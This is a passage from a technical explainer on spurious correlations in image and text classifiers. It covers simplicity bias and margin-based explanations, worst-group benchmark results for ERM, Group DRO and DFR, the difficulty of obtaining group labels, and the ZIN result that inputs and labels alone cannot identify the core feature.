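A different classifier is best if the aim is to minimize the worst group's error. Garg and colleagues prove that no linear classifier in this model can have a worst-group error below Φ(−1), or 15.9%. The two groups' mean scores, divided by the standard deviation, are (w_c + 2w_s) / ‖w‖ and (w_c − 2w_s) / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The smaller of the two can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only when w_s is zero. The best classifier for the worst group therefore ignores the attribute, which lowers training accuracy by more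 than ten points.

### Second cause: the core feature would be enough, but training favours the attribute

When a duck is plainly visible, the attribute adds no information about the class, but networks often use it anyway, so the explanation must be how they are trained.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, help to separate the two causes. They study linear regression with a label that depends only on the core feature and random noise. With enough data and no regularisation (no penalty on large weights), the regression learns zero reliance on the attribute on average, because the attribute can't help to predict the label noise. The worked example also used unregularised linear regression, but it learned heavy reliance because its noise blurs the core feature and the attribute supplies the missing information.

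**Simplicity bias.** Trained networks tend to pick up easily learned features before harder ones. Ye and colleagues describe the tendency as a preference for less complex patterns, such as backgrounds, even when all the features predict equally well. The 2026 paper *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for when this happens early in training. The network learns the attribute faster than the core feature if

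β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the attribute and core features and α plays the part of ρ. At a correlation of 0.95 the attribute has to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature to be learned first. At 0.75 it has to be twice as strong.

The worked example meets the condition, since 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 is greater than 1, and its first training step shows the effect. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Starting from zero, the first step changes the weights on the attribute and the core feature in the ratio 1.8 to 1. A classifier stopped after that step would get 98.7% of majority examples right but only 10.3% of minority examples. Further training raises accuracy on minority examples to 23.2%. Several methods use this concentration of early mistakes among minority examples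 to find them when nobody has recorded the attribute.

**Geometric skew.** *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses a deliberately easy task in which the core feature determines the label, a straight boundary separates the classes, and the attribute is an imperfect guide to the label. Linear classifiers still use the attribute, so simplicity doesn't explain every case.

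Their explanation uses margins. An example's margin is its score multiplied by its label, so it is positive when the classifier is correct. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent on the usual classification losses approaches this classifier if the classes are separable and training continues long enough.

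With only four kinds of point, core feature ±1 and attribute ±1, the maximum-margin classifier gives the attribute no weight. Real data differ because harder examples turn up as a dataset grows. A large majority group contains some very unclear birds, and a small minority group may contain none. Suppose the hardest majority birds have a core feature of 1 and the hardest minority birds a core feature of 3 (invented numbers, in the direction of the correct label). The requirements are:

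w_c + w_s ≥ 1 for the majority

3 w_c − w_s ≥ 1 for the minority

Using the core feature alone takes w_c = 1, with a squared length of 1. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 meet both requirements with a squared length of 0.5, the smallest of any weights that do. The model will then misclassify a new minority bird whose core feature is below 1, because the attribute outweighs the core feature.

Nagarajan and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let r be the length of the core-only weights needed for the minority examples, divided by the length needed for all examples. If the attribute takes the values ±1, its weight satisfies

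1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1

When r is below 1/16, the attribute's weight exceeds 0.5, and reversing the attribute is enough to misclassify an example that was exactly at the margin. When r is 1, the upper bound is zero and the attribute has no effect. The paper reports the growth in weight length on two image collections but assumes it without proof.

**Statistical skew.** Even where the maximum-margin classifier ignores the attribute, gradient descent may take too long to reach that classifier. In the four-point dataset, the first steps increase the attribute's weight in proportion to 2ρ − 1, as in the worked example. Later steps should undo this, but by then the model already classifies most examples correctly with some confidence, so the corrections are tiny. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the attribute's share of the score shrinks only in proportion to 1 / ln t, where t is the training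 time. Halving that share requires squaring the training time, for instance from a thousand steps to a million.

To test this effect separately from the geometric one, they copied majority images until these outnumbered minority images ten to one. Copying doesn't change the hardest examples, so the maximum-margin classifier stays the same. But networks trained on the copied data relied more on the attribute, with both handwritten digits and small colour photographs. In the linear tasks they study, removing both skews also removes the reliance.

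Puli and colleagues (2023) argued that the preference for large margins itself causes the failure, even where the core feature determines the label exactly. For example, suppose the attribute feature is exactly 2a, the core feature is exactly y, and there are many coordinates of pure noise. A weight of 1 on the core feature gives every example a value of 1. Weights of 0.4 on the attribute feature and 0.2 on the core feature give majority examples the same value, 0.8 + 0.2, but the squared length of the weight vector is a fifth as large.

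Minority examples now score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the classifier has to use their noise to fit them. If there are few of them and many noise coordinates, this adds very little to the length of the weight vector, so the solution that uses only the core feature does not have the largest margin. The classifier has not fitted the noise in a new minority example, so it misclassifies that example.

### Model size and regularisation

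A model that uses noise to fit examples that go against the correlation is memorising them, and a larger model can memorise more. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, measured how model size affects worst-group error when training gives every group equal total weight. On CelebA, this error was 25.6% for the smallest network and above 60% for networks large enough to fit every training image, although average error fell. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% among small models and 42.4% among large ones. With plain ERM, worst-group error was high at every size.

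The researchers explain the effect by counting the examples a model must memorise. Out of 1,000 examples in the worked case, a rule based on the core feature alone misclassifies 159, and a rule based on the attribute alone misclassifies 70. If a model can memorise the exceptions and training favours small weights, it will learn the rule with fewer exceptions, which here is the attribute rule. The argument requires a large majority and an attribute that is clearer than the core feature, and the experiments support this. On synthetic data with equally large groups, or with a sufficiently unclear attribute, larger models did better on the worst group. The same happened on the image datasets after the researchers discarded majority images until all groups were equal in size. The explanation depends mostly on noise in the core feature, so the effect of model size is partly due to the first cause.

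Bombari and Mondelli extend the account to plain ERM and to cases where the core features are enough to predict the label. In their analysis, regularisation makes the model rely on the attribute. Suppose the core and attribute features each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the label equals the core feature. Without a penalty, regression gives them weights of 1 and 0. If the loss also includes 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, the weights become 0.725 and 0.225. Spreading the weight over two correlated features reduces accuracy a little but makes the sum of squares much smaller.

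They then prove that a certain kind of very wide network behaves like a regularised linear regression even when its developer sets the penalty to zero. Such a network can therefore rely on the attribute without explicit regularisation. How much it relies on the attribute depends on its activation function (the non-linear step applied to each unit). Reliance remained clearly above zero with a common activation function and almost vanished with a nearly linear one. Larger models don't have to be more reliant in every design, so the 2020 result looks less like a general rule about model size.

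Their work also makes "simple" measurable. A background is easy to learn when its pixels vary together in a few dominant directions. When they removed those directions from the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs, the models relied on the background less.

### More data and other optimisers

The explanations from 2020 leave open whether more data would help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer that it depends on the cause. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A candidate rule p has a total cost of

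L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the extra cost per label of using p instead of the true probabilities.

Suppose a background rule takes 100 bits to describe, a rule about birds takes 2,000 (both figures are invented), and the bird determines the label. At ρ = 0.95, the background rule needs an extra 0.286 bits per label, so the bird rule gives a shorter total description after 1,900 / 0.286, or about 6,600, examples. At ρ = 0.99, the background rule needs only 0.081 extra bits per label, and the bird rule gives the shorter description after about 23,500 examples. At ρ = 1, the background rule needs no extra bits, so its description is always shorter.

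So more data weakens the second cause but strengthens the first. If a complicated cue adds real information about the label in the training data, then with a large enough dataset the improvement in fit will eventually outweigh the added complexity. The model will then move from using the core feature to using a mixture of the two, which fails when the cue changes. The model can therefore be most reliable at intermediate dataset sizes.

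Marty and colleagues checked this on digits that carried both a colour and a small watermark. Across their configurations, the dataset size at which the theory predicted a switch had a correlation of 0.976 with the size at which trained networks switched. The theory predicts a sudden switch because it covers only rules that use one kind of feature at a time, but the networks switched gradually.

Simplicity bias also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method, with Muon, a newer and faster one. In the paper's theory, SGD learns features one at a time, strongest first, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same rate.

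Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with one extra pixel whose position indicated the correct answer. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the stronger feature and networks trained with SGD relied on it for longer, so their best accuracy on digits without the pixel was higher than that of networks trained with Muon. When the pixel was bright, the SGD networks learned the pixel first and Muon did better. They show that the simplicity bias of SGD protects the model whenever the core feature is the stronger one, although earlier work had held that this bias is a disadvantage when there are spurious features. A developer who doesn't know the attribute can't tell in advance which case applies, so changing the optimiser could help or hurt.

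Waterbirds probably involves both causes, since some birds are clear and others are small or partly hidden. The distinction still matters for correction, because only under the second cause can a classifier ignore the attribute and fit the training data equally well. A different training procedure might find that classifier. Under the first cause, ignoring the attribute lowers training accuracy, so a correction has to optimize something else.

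### The size of the gap on benchmarks

Gourabathina and colleagues report results for ERM on seven datasets, averaging each result over three training runs without group labels. Two of the datasets are tables of hospital records, GRACE for patients with acute coronary syndrome and MIMIC-IV for patients in intensive care.

| Dataset | Worst group | Average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 88.6% | 46.9 |
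| CelebA | 57.6% | 95.0% | 37.4 |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 85.4% | 22.2 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 84.1% | 15.0 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 81.0% | 14.6 |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1% | 80.0% | 7.9 |
| GRACE | 93.3% | 95.1% | 1.8 |

The largest gap is on CheXpert, one of the datasets where spurious correlation may not be the main problem. GRACE shows that ERM sometimes treats all recorded groups nearly alike.

The gap on Waterbirds is fairly small partly because the average is low. The test set splits backgrounds evenly, so the 84.1% average is already an accuracy at ρ′ = 0.5. Garg and colleagues report an average of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 63.3% for ERM. Their average is most likely higher because it weights the groups as in training. If accuracy changes linearly with the correlation, 97.3% at 0.95 and 84.1% at 0.5 imply a loss of about 0.3 percentage points for each 0.01 drop in correlation,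 less than half the slope in the worked example. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different training runs.

Park and colleagues report the same two Waterbirds figures, 69.1% and 84.1%, with the same spread between runs. They credit these figures to the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, so the match is not independent confirmation.

ERM's results on two datasets of handwritten digits lie at the extremes. In the five-colour version of coloured MNIST, colour matches the class in 99.5% of training images and is unrelated to it in the test images. ERM averages 20.1% accuracy and scores 0.0% on its worst group, almost exactly what a classifier that used only colour would get. In the other dataset, the task is to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the designers removed 95% of the eights from the training set. ERM still gets 93.9% on the worst group, which Garg and colleagues attribute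 to a mild simplicity bias on that dataset. Rarity alone evidently did little harm there, since an eight is not much harder to learn than the other digits.

### Why held-out data does not reveal the failure

A developer who holds back part of the training collection tests the model at ρ′ = ρ, the one point on the line where the model was trained to do well. In the worked example, the least-squares classifier scores 94.6% on that test and the core-only classifier scores 84.1%, so a developer who chose by held-out accuracy would pick the one that fails when the correlation changes. A larger held-out set would only make the 94.6% estimate more precise. Checking each label separately doesn't help either, because the accuracy is 94.6% for both labels.

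Developers commonly use held-out data to choose the strength of regularisation, and this can also increase the model's reliance on the attribute. Bombari and Mondelli prove, for Gaussian data and a large enough sample, that the strength with the lowest held-out loss lies in a range where reliance on the attribute is above zero and still rising with the strength. The attribute helps to predict the label in the distribution the held-out data come from, so using it lowers the held-out loss.

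The test can't distinguish between two models that score equally well. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) cites D'Amour and colleagues (2022), who found across many areas of machine learning that models with equivalent training performance can behave differently once deployed. On CelebA, for example, the model with the highest average accuracy among three published ERM results has the lowest worst-group accuracy. The averages are 95.0%, 95.1% and 95.7%, and the corresponding worst-group accuracies are 57.6%, 62.6% and 40.3%.

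In the worked example, the classifier gets about 54 of 1,000 held-out examples wrong, and 38 of those mistakes are among the 50 minority examples. If the attribute were recorded, the developer would see at once that the classifier gets three-quarters of this small group wrong. Without it, 54 mistakes in 1,000 look like the ordinary error rate of a good classifier. Testing on a hundred examples from a source where ρ′ is 0.5 would expose the problem, since the classifier would get only about 61 right instead of 95, but a developer who doesn't know the attribute can't tell which source that would be.

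## Establishing which attribute labels exist, and why they usually do not suffice

With attribute labels, the developer in the worked example would have seen the failure in the held-out data. The same labels can also help correct the model, in ways that depend on which examples have them. Developers should therefore start by finding out which attribute labels they already have and which they could collect.

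### Levels of information

- Every training example has a group label. The developer can weight or balance the groups while training the whole network.
- A small separate set has group labels. The developer can retrain part of a finished model on balanced groups, or use the small set to guess the labels of the remaining examples.
- A validation set has group labels, and the developer uses them only to choose settings, as in Just Train Twice (JTT), which treats a first model's mistakes as likely minority examples.
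- Some attributes have labels and others don't. Any of the methods above will run, but only on the groups that the recorded attributes define.
- There are no group labels. The developer has to infer the groups or correct the model without them.

The second and third levels differ only in how the developer uses the labels. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) argues that anyone who has group labels for tuning should also train on them.

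### Group DRO

The simplest use of a fully labelled training set is to discard majority examples until all groups are the same size. In Waterbirds this leaves only 224 of the 4,795 images, yet Kirichenko and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for this method. Sampling every group equally often keeps all the data, but it doesn't always help, because a rare group isn't always difficult. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 64.8% with equal sampling, slightly below the 66.4% they got with ERM.

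Their own method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), sets the weights according to the losses during training:

1. Give each of the m groups the same weight, q = 1/m.
2. Pick a group g at random, with equal chances, and draw a training example from it.
3. Compute the model's loss ℓ on that example and multiply the group's weight by exp(η · ℓ), where η is a small step size.
4. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
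5. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, scaling the adjustment by the group's weight. Return to step 2.

Suppose the four Waterbirds groups have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5, and η is 0.01. If the losses stayed fixed, the weights after 100 draws from each group would be 13%, 14%, 23% and 51%. In practice, the loss of the hardest group falls as its weight grows, and the weight moves towards whichever group now has the highest loss. The trained model can classify an example without its group label.

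Group DRO fails if the network can fit every training example, because every group's loss then approaches zero and no group has a high loss to prioritise. With standard settings on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues' model classified every group correctly in training but only 41.1% of the worst group correctly in testing, the same as ERM. They had to stop the network from fitting the data perfectly, by ending training early or penalising large weights much more than usual. With the stronger penalty, worst-group test accuracy rose to 86.7% for Group DRO and fell to 37.8% for ERM.

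Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing, so the researchers added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

### Deep feature reweighting

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko and colleagues, needs far fewer group labels. It relies on the structure of a neural network, whose earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers called features. The last layer then combines the features into a score for each label. DFR keeps the features and replaces the last layer:

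1. Train the network with ordinary ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Take a separate set that has group labels. Keep all of its smallest group and a random sample of equal size from each other group.
3. Run these balanced examples through the network and record their features.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to the recorded features by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
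5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times with different random samples, and average the resulting weights.

The attribute doesn't predict the label in the balanced set, so using it doesn't help the new layer classify the examples. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) points out that the method depends on such a set. It also depends on the ERM network having learned the core feature, even if its old last layer gave that feature too little weight.

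Kirichenko and colleagues tested the second condition by training a network on Waterbirds images without any minority examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on balanced data scored 94.7% on the same grey images, so the first network had learned the birds' features almost as well.

That network had already trained on ImageNet, a large general photograph collection, which probably helped. The researchers also trained a small network from scratch on coloured digits whose colour matched the class 99.5% of the time. DFR raised its worst-group accuracy from 0.0% to 80.4%, though a network trained without the correlation reached 94.5%. Retraining the last layer therefore recovers much of the core feature but not always all of it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) observe in *Not Only the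 Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard key information before the last layer. They instead retrain on features selected from all layers and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

### The scores to beat

Kirichenko and colleagues compare worst-group accuracy across methods that use different amounts of group information. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) uses the labelled validation set to predict group labels for the training data.

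| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| JTT | validation, for tuning only | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| SSA | validation, for training | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| DFR | validation, for training | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

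To match the best of these, a method without group labels would need to score about 93% on Waterbirds, 90% on CelebA, 78% on MultiNLI and 70% on CivilComments. The correction lowers average accuracy. DFR averaged 94.2% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CivilComments, compared with 98.1% and 92.1% for ERM.

These figures are less certain for the text datasets. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* reports 70.8% for DFR on MultiNLI and 81.8% on CivilComments, the second nearly twelve points above the figure in the table. The paper's own label-free method scores 80.2% on CivilComments, which is higher than the table's figure for DFR but lower than the paper's. On CheXpert, the same paper reports 72.7% for DFR and 22.0% for ERM. Gourabathina and colleagues report a similar 71.7% for DFR but 41.7% for ERM, so the apparent improvement depends heavily on whose ERM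 model is the baseline.

### How few labels are enough

DFR uses group labels only for the validation set and performs about as well as Group DRO. The validation set has 1,199 images for Waterbirds, a quarter of the training set's size, and 19,867 for CelebA, about an eighth. Each fit of the last layer uses even fewer labelled examples, because it takes the same number from every group. In MultiNLI, the smallest of the six validation groups has 613 sentence pairs, so each fit uses 3,678 of the 82,462 pairs.

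But a developer usually has to label many examples to find enough from the smallest group. The Waterbirds validation set has roughly 140 waterbirds on land because its makers placed half the waterbirds there. If it had the training set's proportions, its 1,199 images would include about 14. At that rate, a developer labelling images at random would need about 12,000 to find 140, which is two and a half times the size of the training set. A developer who can name the attribute can search for minority examples directly, which takes much less work.

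Delzer and Bender tested correction methods with little data and a validation set as skewed as the training set. They found too few minority examples to tune the methods reliably or choose between models. The published results therefore show that a small balanced set can be enough, but not that a small random sample would be.

### Why labels are missing

Some attributes are much harder to label than others. For MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues could label every pair automatically by searching the second sentence for "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". Labelling the background of a photograph requires a person or another model, and labelling a medical attribute may require a specialist.

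Some attributes are easy to record but sensitive. European data protection law restricts the processing of information about race, religion, health and sexual orientation, so a developer may be unable to collect the labels needed to detect failures on these groups. Existing records can also be incomplete. In the hospital data that Gourabathina and colleagues took from MIMIC-IV, race is "other" or "unknown" in 33,014 of 431,231 records (7.7%).

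Other attributes are hard to name in advance. The pneumonia detector in the background section comes from *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018). It relied on hospital-specific markers, which Kirichenko and colleagues describe as metal tokens in the scans. A developer who suspected a difference between hospitals could have used the hospital's name as a stand-in for the token, but a developer without that suspicion would have had no reason to form groups by hospital.

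The group labels in CheXpert would not have helped, because they cover race and gender. A model could perform equally well on all of those groups and still rely on a token in the corner of the scan. Similarly, according to Delzer and Bender, some networks have "detected" cancer from staining patterns specific to a laboratory or scanner, which an annotator would struggle to describe, let alone label.

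Labels for the hospital site would not make the problem easy, because one group can be very rare. A more recent benchmark by Yang and colleagues includes CXRMultisite, a collection of chest X-rays from more than one site, with 338,134 training images. Its largest group has 299,089 images and its smallest has 574, or 0.17% of the total. Finding 140 images from the smallest group would require labelling about 82,000 images chosen at random.

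A group may also start to matter only after deployment. Gourabathina and colleagues give the example of cardiovascular research, which historically included too few women, leaving gaps in the evidence on how well treatments work for them. A patient's sex is easy to record, but a label helps correct a model only if the developer realises that the group is relevant.

Labelling every plausible attribute would avoid having to guess, but it would multiply the number of groups, which weakens the guarantee for Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the expected gap between the method's worst-group loss and the lowest achievable one is at most proportional to m/√T after T steps with m groups, ignoring a term that grows slowly with m. Going from 4 groups to 64 makes this bound 16 times as large, so the same guarantee requires at least 256 times as many steps. Neural network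 losses aren't convex, so the bound is only a rough guide to how they behave.

### What can happen to an omitted group

Suppose a developer has labels for every relevant group except one. Training on the known groups might seem at worst harmless to the missing one, but Proposition 3.3 in Gourabathina and colleagues shows that this isn't guaranteed. It compares ERM with a robust model that minimises the worst loss over the known groups. For any division of the population into two or more groups, there is at least one group whose omission has one of these consequences:

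- ERM is already a best solution for the remaining groups, so robust training can't lower their worst loss any further.
- At least one of the best robust solutions for the remaining groups has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group.

An invented case illustrates the second consequence. A developer can choose among three bird classifiers, and nobody has recorded which birds are far from the camera.

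| Group | Share | Loss of model A | Loss of model B | Loss of model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most pictures | 80% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Waterbirds on land | 10% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Distant birds | 10% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Average | | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

ERM picks model A, which has the lowest average loss. Robust training on the first two groups picks model B, because its worst loss on them is only 0.20. But model B's loss on distant birds is 0.60, twice model A's 0.30. If the developer had labels for all three groups, robust training would pick model C, whose worst loss is 0.35.

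The proof uses the fact that ERM has the lowest possible average loss. Any model with different group losses must therefore do worse than ERM on at least one group, or its average would be lower. If the robust model for the complete set of groups differs from ERM, the proof omits a group on which that model does worse than ERM.

If robust training on the remaining groups can't reduce their worst loss below the old optimum, the old robust model is still a best solution, and it is worse than ERM on the omitted group. If robust training can reduce that loss, the new model must do at least as badly on the omitted group as the old robust model did. Otherwise its worst loss over all the groups would be lower than that of the best possible model. A similar argument, omitting the group on which ERM does best, covers the case where ERM is itself the best robust model for all the groups.

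The proposition is fairly weak. It establishes that a vulnerable group exists, but not which group it is or how much harm to expect, and many omitted groups may be unharmed. It also assumes that training finds the exact optimum for the whole population. It is useful as a warning that good results on every recorded group do not guarantee good results on the others.

To see how large the harm can be, Gourabathina and colleagues generated data in which one feature agreed with the label in the known groups and opposed it in the unknown group, while a second feature did the reverse. Across twelve settings, Group DRO's accuracy on the unknown group was between 6 and 40 percentage points lower than ERM's. In one setting, accuracy was 84.9% with ERM and 49.1% with Group DRO. This test is particularly unfavourable to Group DRO because the groups conflict directly and the unknown group's examples received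 no weight. In a real project, those examples would usually be mixed in with the recorded groups and would still have some influence.

### A test with partial labels

Gourabathina and colleagues also tested partial knowledge on real data. For CivilComments, they revealed whether a comment mentioned one identity, such as Black people, and formed four groups from that attribute and the toxicity label. They then measured worst-group accuracy over 16 groups covering all eight identities.

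The comparison includes automatic feature reweighting (AFR) and MARLA, the paper's own method. AFR retrains the last layer with extra weight on examples that the ERM model predicts poorly, and uses the known groups only for tuning. MARLA makes a restricted correction based on the first model's errors.

| Method | Black known | LGBTQ known | Muslim known |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.0% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
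| AFR | 38.1% | 38.4% | 38.2% |
| Group DRO | 66.7% | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| DFR | 66.5% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| MARLA | 66.1% | 66.8% | 65.2% |

AFR scored about ten points below ERM, so a correction tuned on incomplete groups may be worse than no correction. But each figure is an average of three runs, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points for ERM and nearly 12 for AFR, so the difference could be due to chance.

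With labels for only one identity, Group DRO and DFR scored 15 to 19 points above ERM and came within about seven points of their published scores with complete labels. This is much better than the proposition might suggest, probably because the identities cause similar mistakes. A model that stops treating a mention of Muslims as a sign of toxicity may also rely less on mentions of other groups. Partial labels would probably help less if the hidden attribute had nothing in common with the recorded one, as with race and a metal token.

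AFR also did worse than ERM on GRACE, the heart patient records. When only age was known, AFR's worst-group accuracy was 84.0% and ERM's was 91.1%, with little variation between runs. But only 3.6% of these patients died in hospital, so a model that predicts survival for everyone is right about 96% of the time. In the paper's additional results without group labels, ERM identified 2.3% of the deaths. A method that predicted more deaths could be less accurate but more useful to a doctor, so this result isn't good evidence of harm either.

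### When the relevant groups are known

When a developer knows all the relevant groups, there is a good case for using the labels. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that methods that use them can then be preferable to their own method, MARLA. With complete groups available for tuning, MARLA reached 90.7% on Waterbirds, 85.0% on CelebA and 69.6% on MultiNLI, while DFR, which also trains on group labels, reached 92.9%, 88.3% and 74.7%. But training on the labels doesn't always give the better result. MARLA was ahead on the other four datasets, by between 2.8 points (CivilComments) and 8.1 points (GRACE).

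Approximate attribute labels can provide most of the benefit of exact ones. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment without giving Group DRO the gender labels. Instead, they gave it labels for a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and for four distractors: glasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Together with hair colour, these attributes made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% for ERM. However, the researchers could choose lipstick as a stand-in only because they already knew that gender was the problem.

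## Checking whether inputs and labels are enough

A developer without attribute labels, or a stand-in for them such as lipstick, has only the inputs x and their labels y. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no number of these pairs is enough to determine which feature is spurious.

### One set of data with two explanations

In a hypothetical dataset of digit pictures, the label, the digit's shape and its colour each take one of two values. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of the training pictures, and colour does in 85%. The pictures come from two equally large environments. An environment is a part of the data within which the attribute-label correlation has one fixed strength, such as the X-rays from one hospital. Nobody has recorded which environment each picture came from.

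Two different processes could have produced these pictures:

- If shape is the core feature, a coin toss decides the shape, and the label equals the shape with probability 75%. The colour then matches the label with probability 80% in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2.
- If colour is the core feature, a coin toss decides the colour, and the label equals the colour with probability 85%. The shape then matches the label with probability 80% in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2.

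Multiplying the probabilities gives the share of each kind of picture. For instance, if shape is core, both features agree with the label in 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of the pictures in environment 1.

| Agrees with the label | Shape core: env. 1 | env. 2 | pooled | Colour core: env. 1 | env. 2 | pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 60% | 67.5% | **63.75%** | 68% | 59.5% | **63.75%** |
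| Shape only | 15% | 7.5% | **11.25%** | 12% | 10.5% | **11.25%** |
| Colour only | 20% | 22.5% | **21.25%** | 17% | 25.5% | **21.25%** |
| Neither | 5% | 2.5% | **3.75%** | 3% | 4.5% | **3.75%** |

The pooled columns are identical. Both labels are equally common and the same four shares apply to each, so these shares determine the whole joint distribution of shape, colour and label. They are exact probabilities, so a larger training set would only match them more closely.

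Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label in only 10% of pictures once the classifier is in use. A classifier that follows colour will then be right 10% of the time if shape is core and 85% if colour is core. One that follows shape will be right 75% of the time if shape is core and 10% if colour is core. ERM follows colour because, when the two features disagree in training, colour is right more often (in 21.25% of all training pictures, against 11.25% for shape). We can't tell from the training data whether that is a mistake.

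Recording each example's environment would show whether shape or colour is the core feature. If shape is core, it agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour's agreement changes from 80% in one to 90% in the other. If colour is core, its agreement stays at 85% in both environments and shape's agreement changes.

### The general theorem

Theorem 1 in *ZIN* extends the example to any joint distribution of inputs and labels pooled from several environments, under a mild condition written in the paper as P(x_s, y) ≠ 0, where x_s stands for the spurious features. The paper defines core features as the direct causes of the label. According to the theorem, another process can always generate the same distribution with different core features, at least one of which was spurious in the original process.

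The proof uses the chain rule of probability, which allows a joint distribution to be split in any order. With one core feature c and one attribute a:

P(c, a, y) = P(c) · P(y | c) · P(a | y, c)

P(c, a, y) = P(a) · P(y | a) · P(c | y, a)

The first line generates the data by drawing the core feature, letting it determine the label up to some noise, and then adding the attribute. The second line draws the attribute first and lets *it* determine the label. Both methods give the same data. Lin and colleagues complete the proof by showing that a fixed function and an independent random number are enough to carry out each step. In the digit example, the second method would draw a number between 0 and 1 and make the label differ from the colour whenever the number is below 0.15. If there are several core features, exchanging one of them for the attribute is enough.

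Waterbirds doesn't quite fit this definition, because the label and the background together produce the picture. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for that case in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* They study graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds, where each graph has a core part and a spurious part. In their example, the core part disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, and the spurious part disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. When the environments are pooled, each part disagrees with the label 20% of the time, so swapping their roles leaves the data unchanged.

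### How IRM and EIIL choose a feature

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from the 2019 paper that introduced coloured MNIST, is a training method that uses recorded environments. It looks for a representation Φ(x) that has the same relation to the label everywhere:

E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂]

for every value h and every pair of environments. The practical version minimises the following sum over environments:

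Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖ ]

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and w, which is fixed at 1, multiplies the model's output. The gradient is zero if scaling the output slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment.

In the digit example with shape as the core feature, the best log-odds for a prediction from colour are ln 4 = 1.39 in environment 1 and ln 9 = 2.20 in environment 2. No single output is best in both, so relying on colour incurs a penalty. The best log-odds for a prediction from shape are ln 3 = 1.10 in both environments, so relying on shape incurs no penalty.

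Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to do without the recorded environments. Their method, EIIL, works in three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM.
2. Keep that model fixed and divide the training examples between two invented environments so that the IRM penalty on the model is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM or group DRO.

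If the reference model follows colour, the division with the largest penalty puts every picture whose colour agrees with the label into one environment and the rest into the other. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments (63.75 / 85 and 11.25 / 15), while colour agrees 100% of the time in one and 0% in the other, so the new model keeps shape and drops colour. This is the right choice if shape is core. But the pooled data are the same if colour is core, so EIIL will make the same division and drop the core feature.

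### Coloured MNIST and its mirror image

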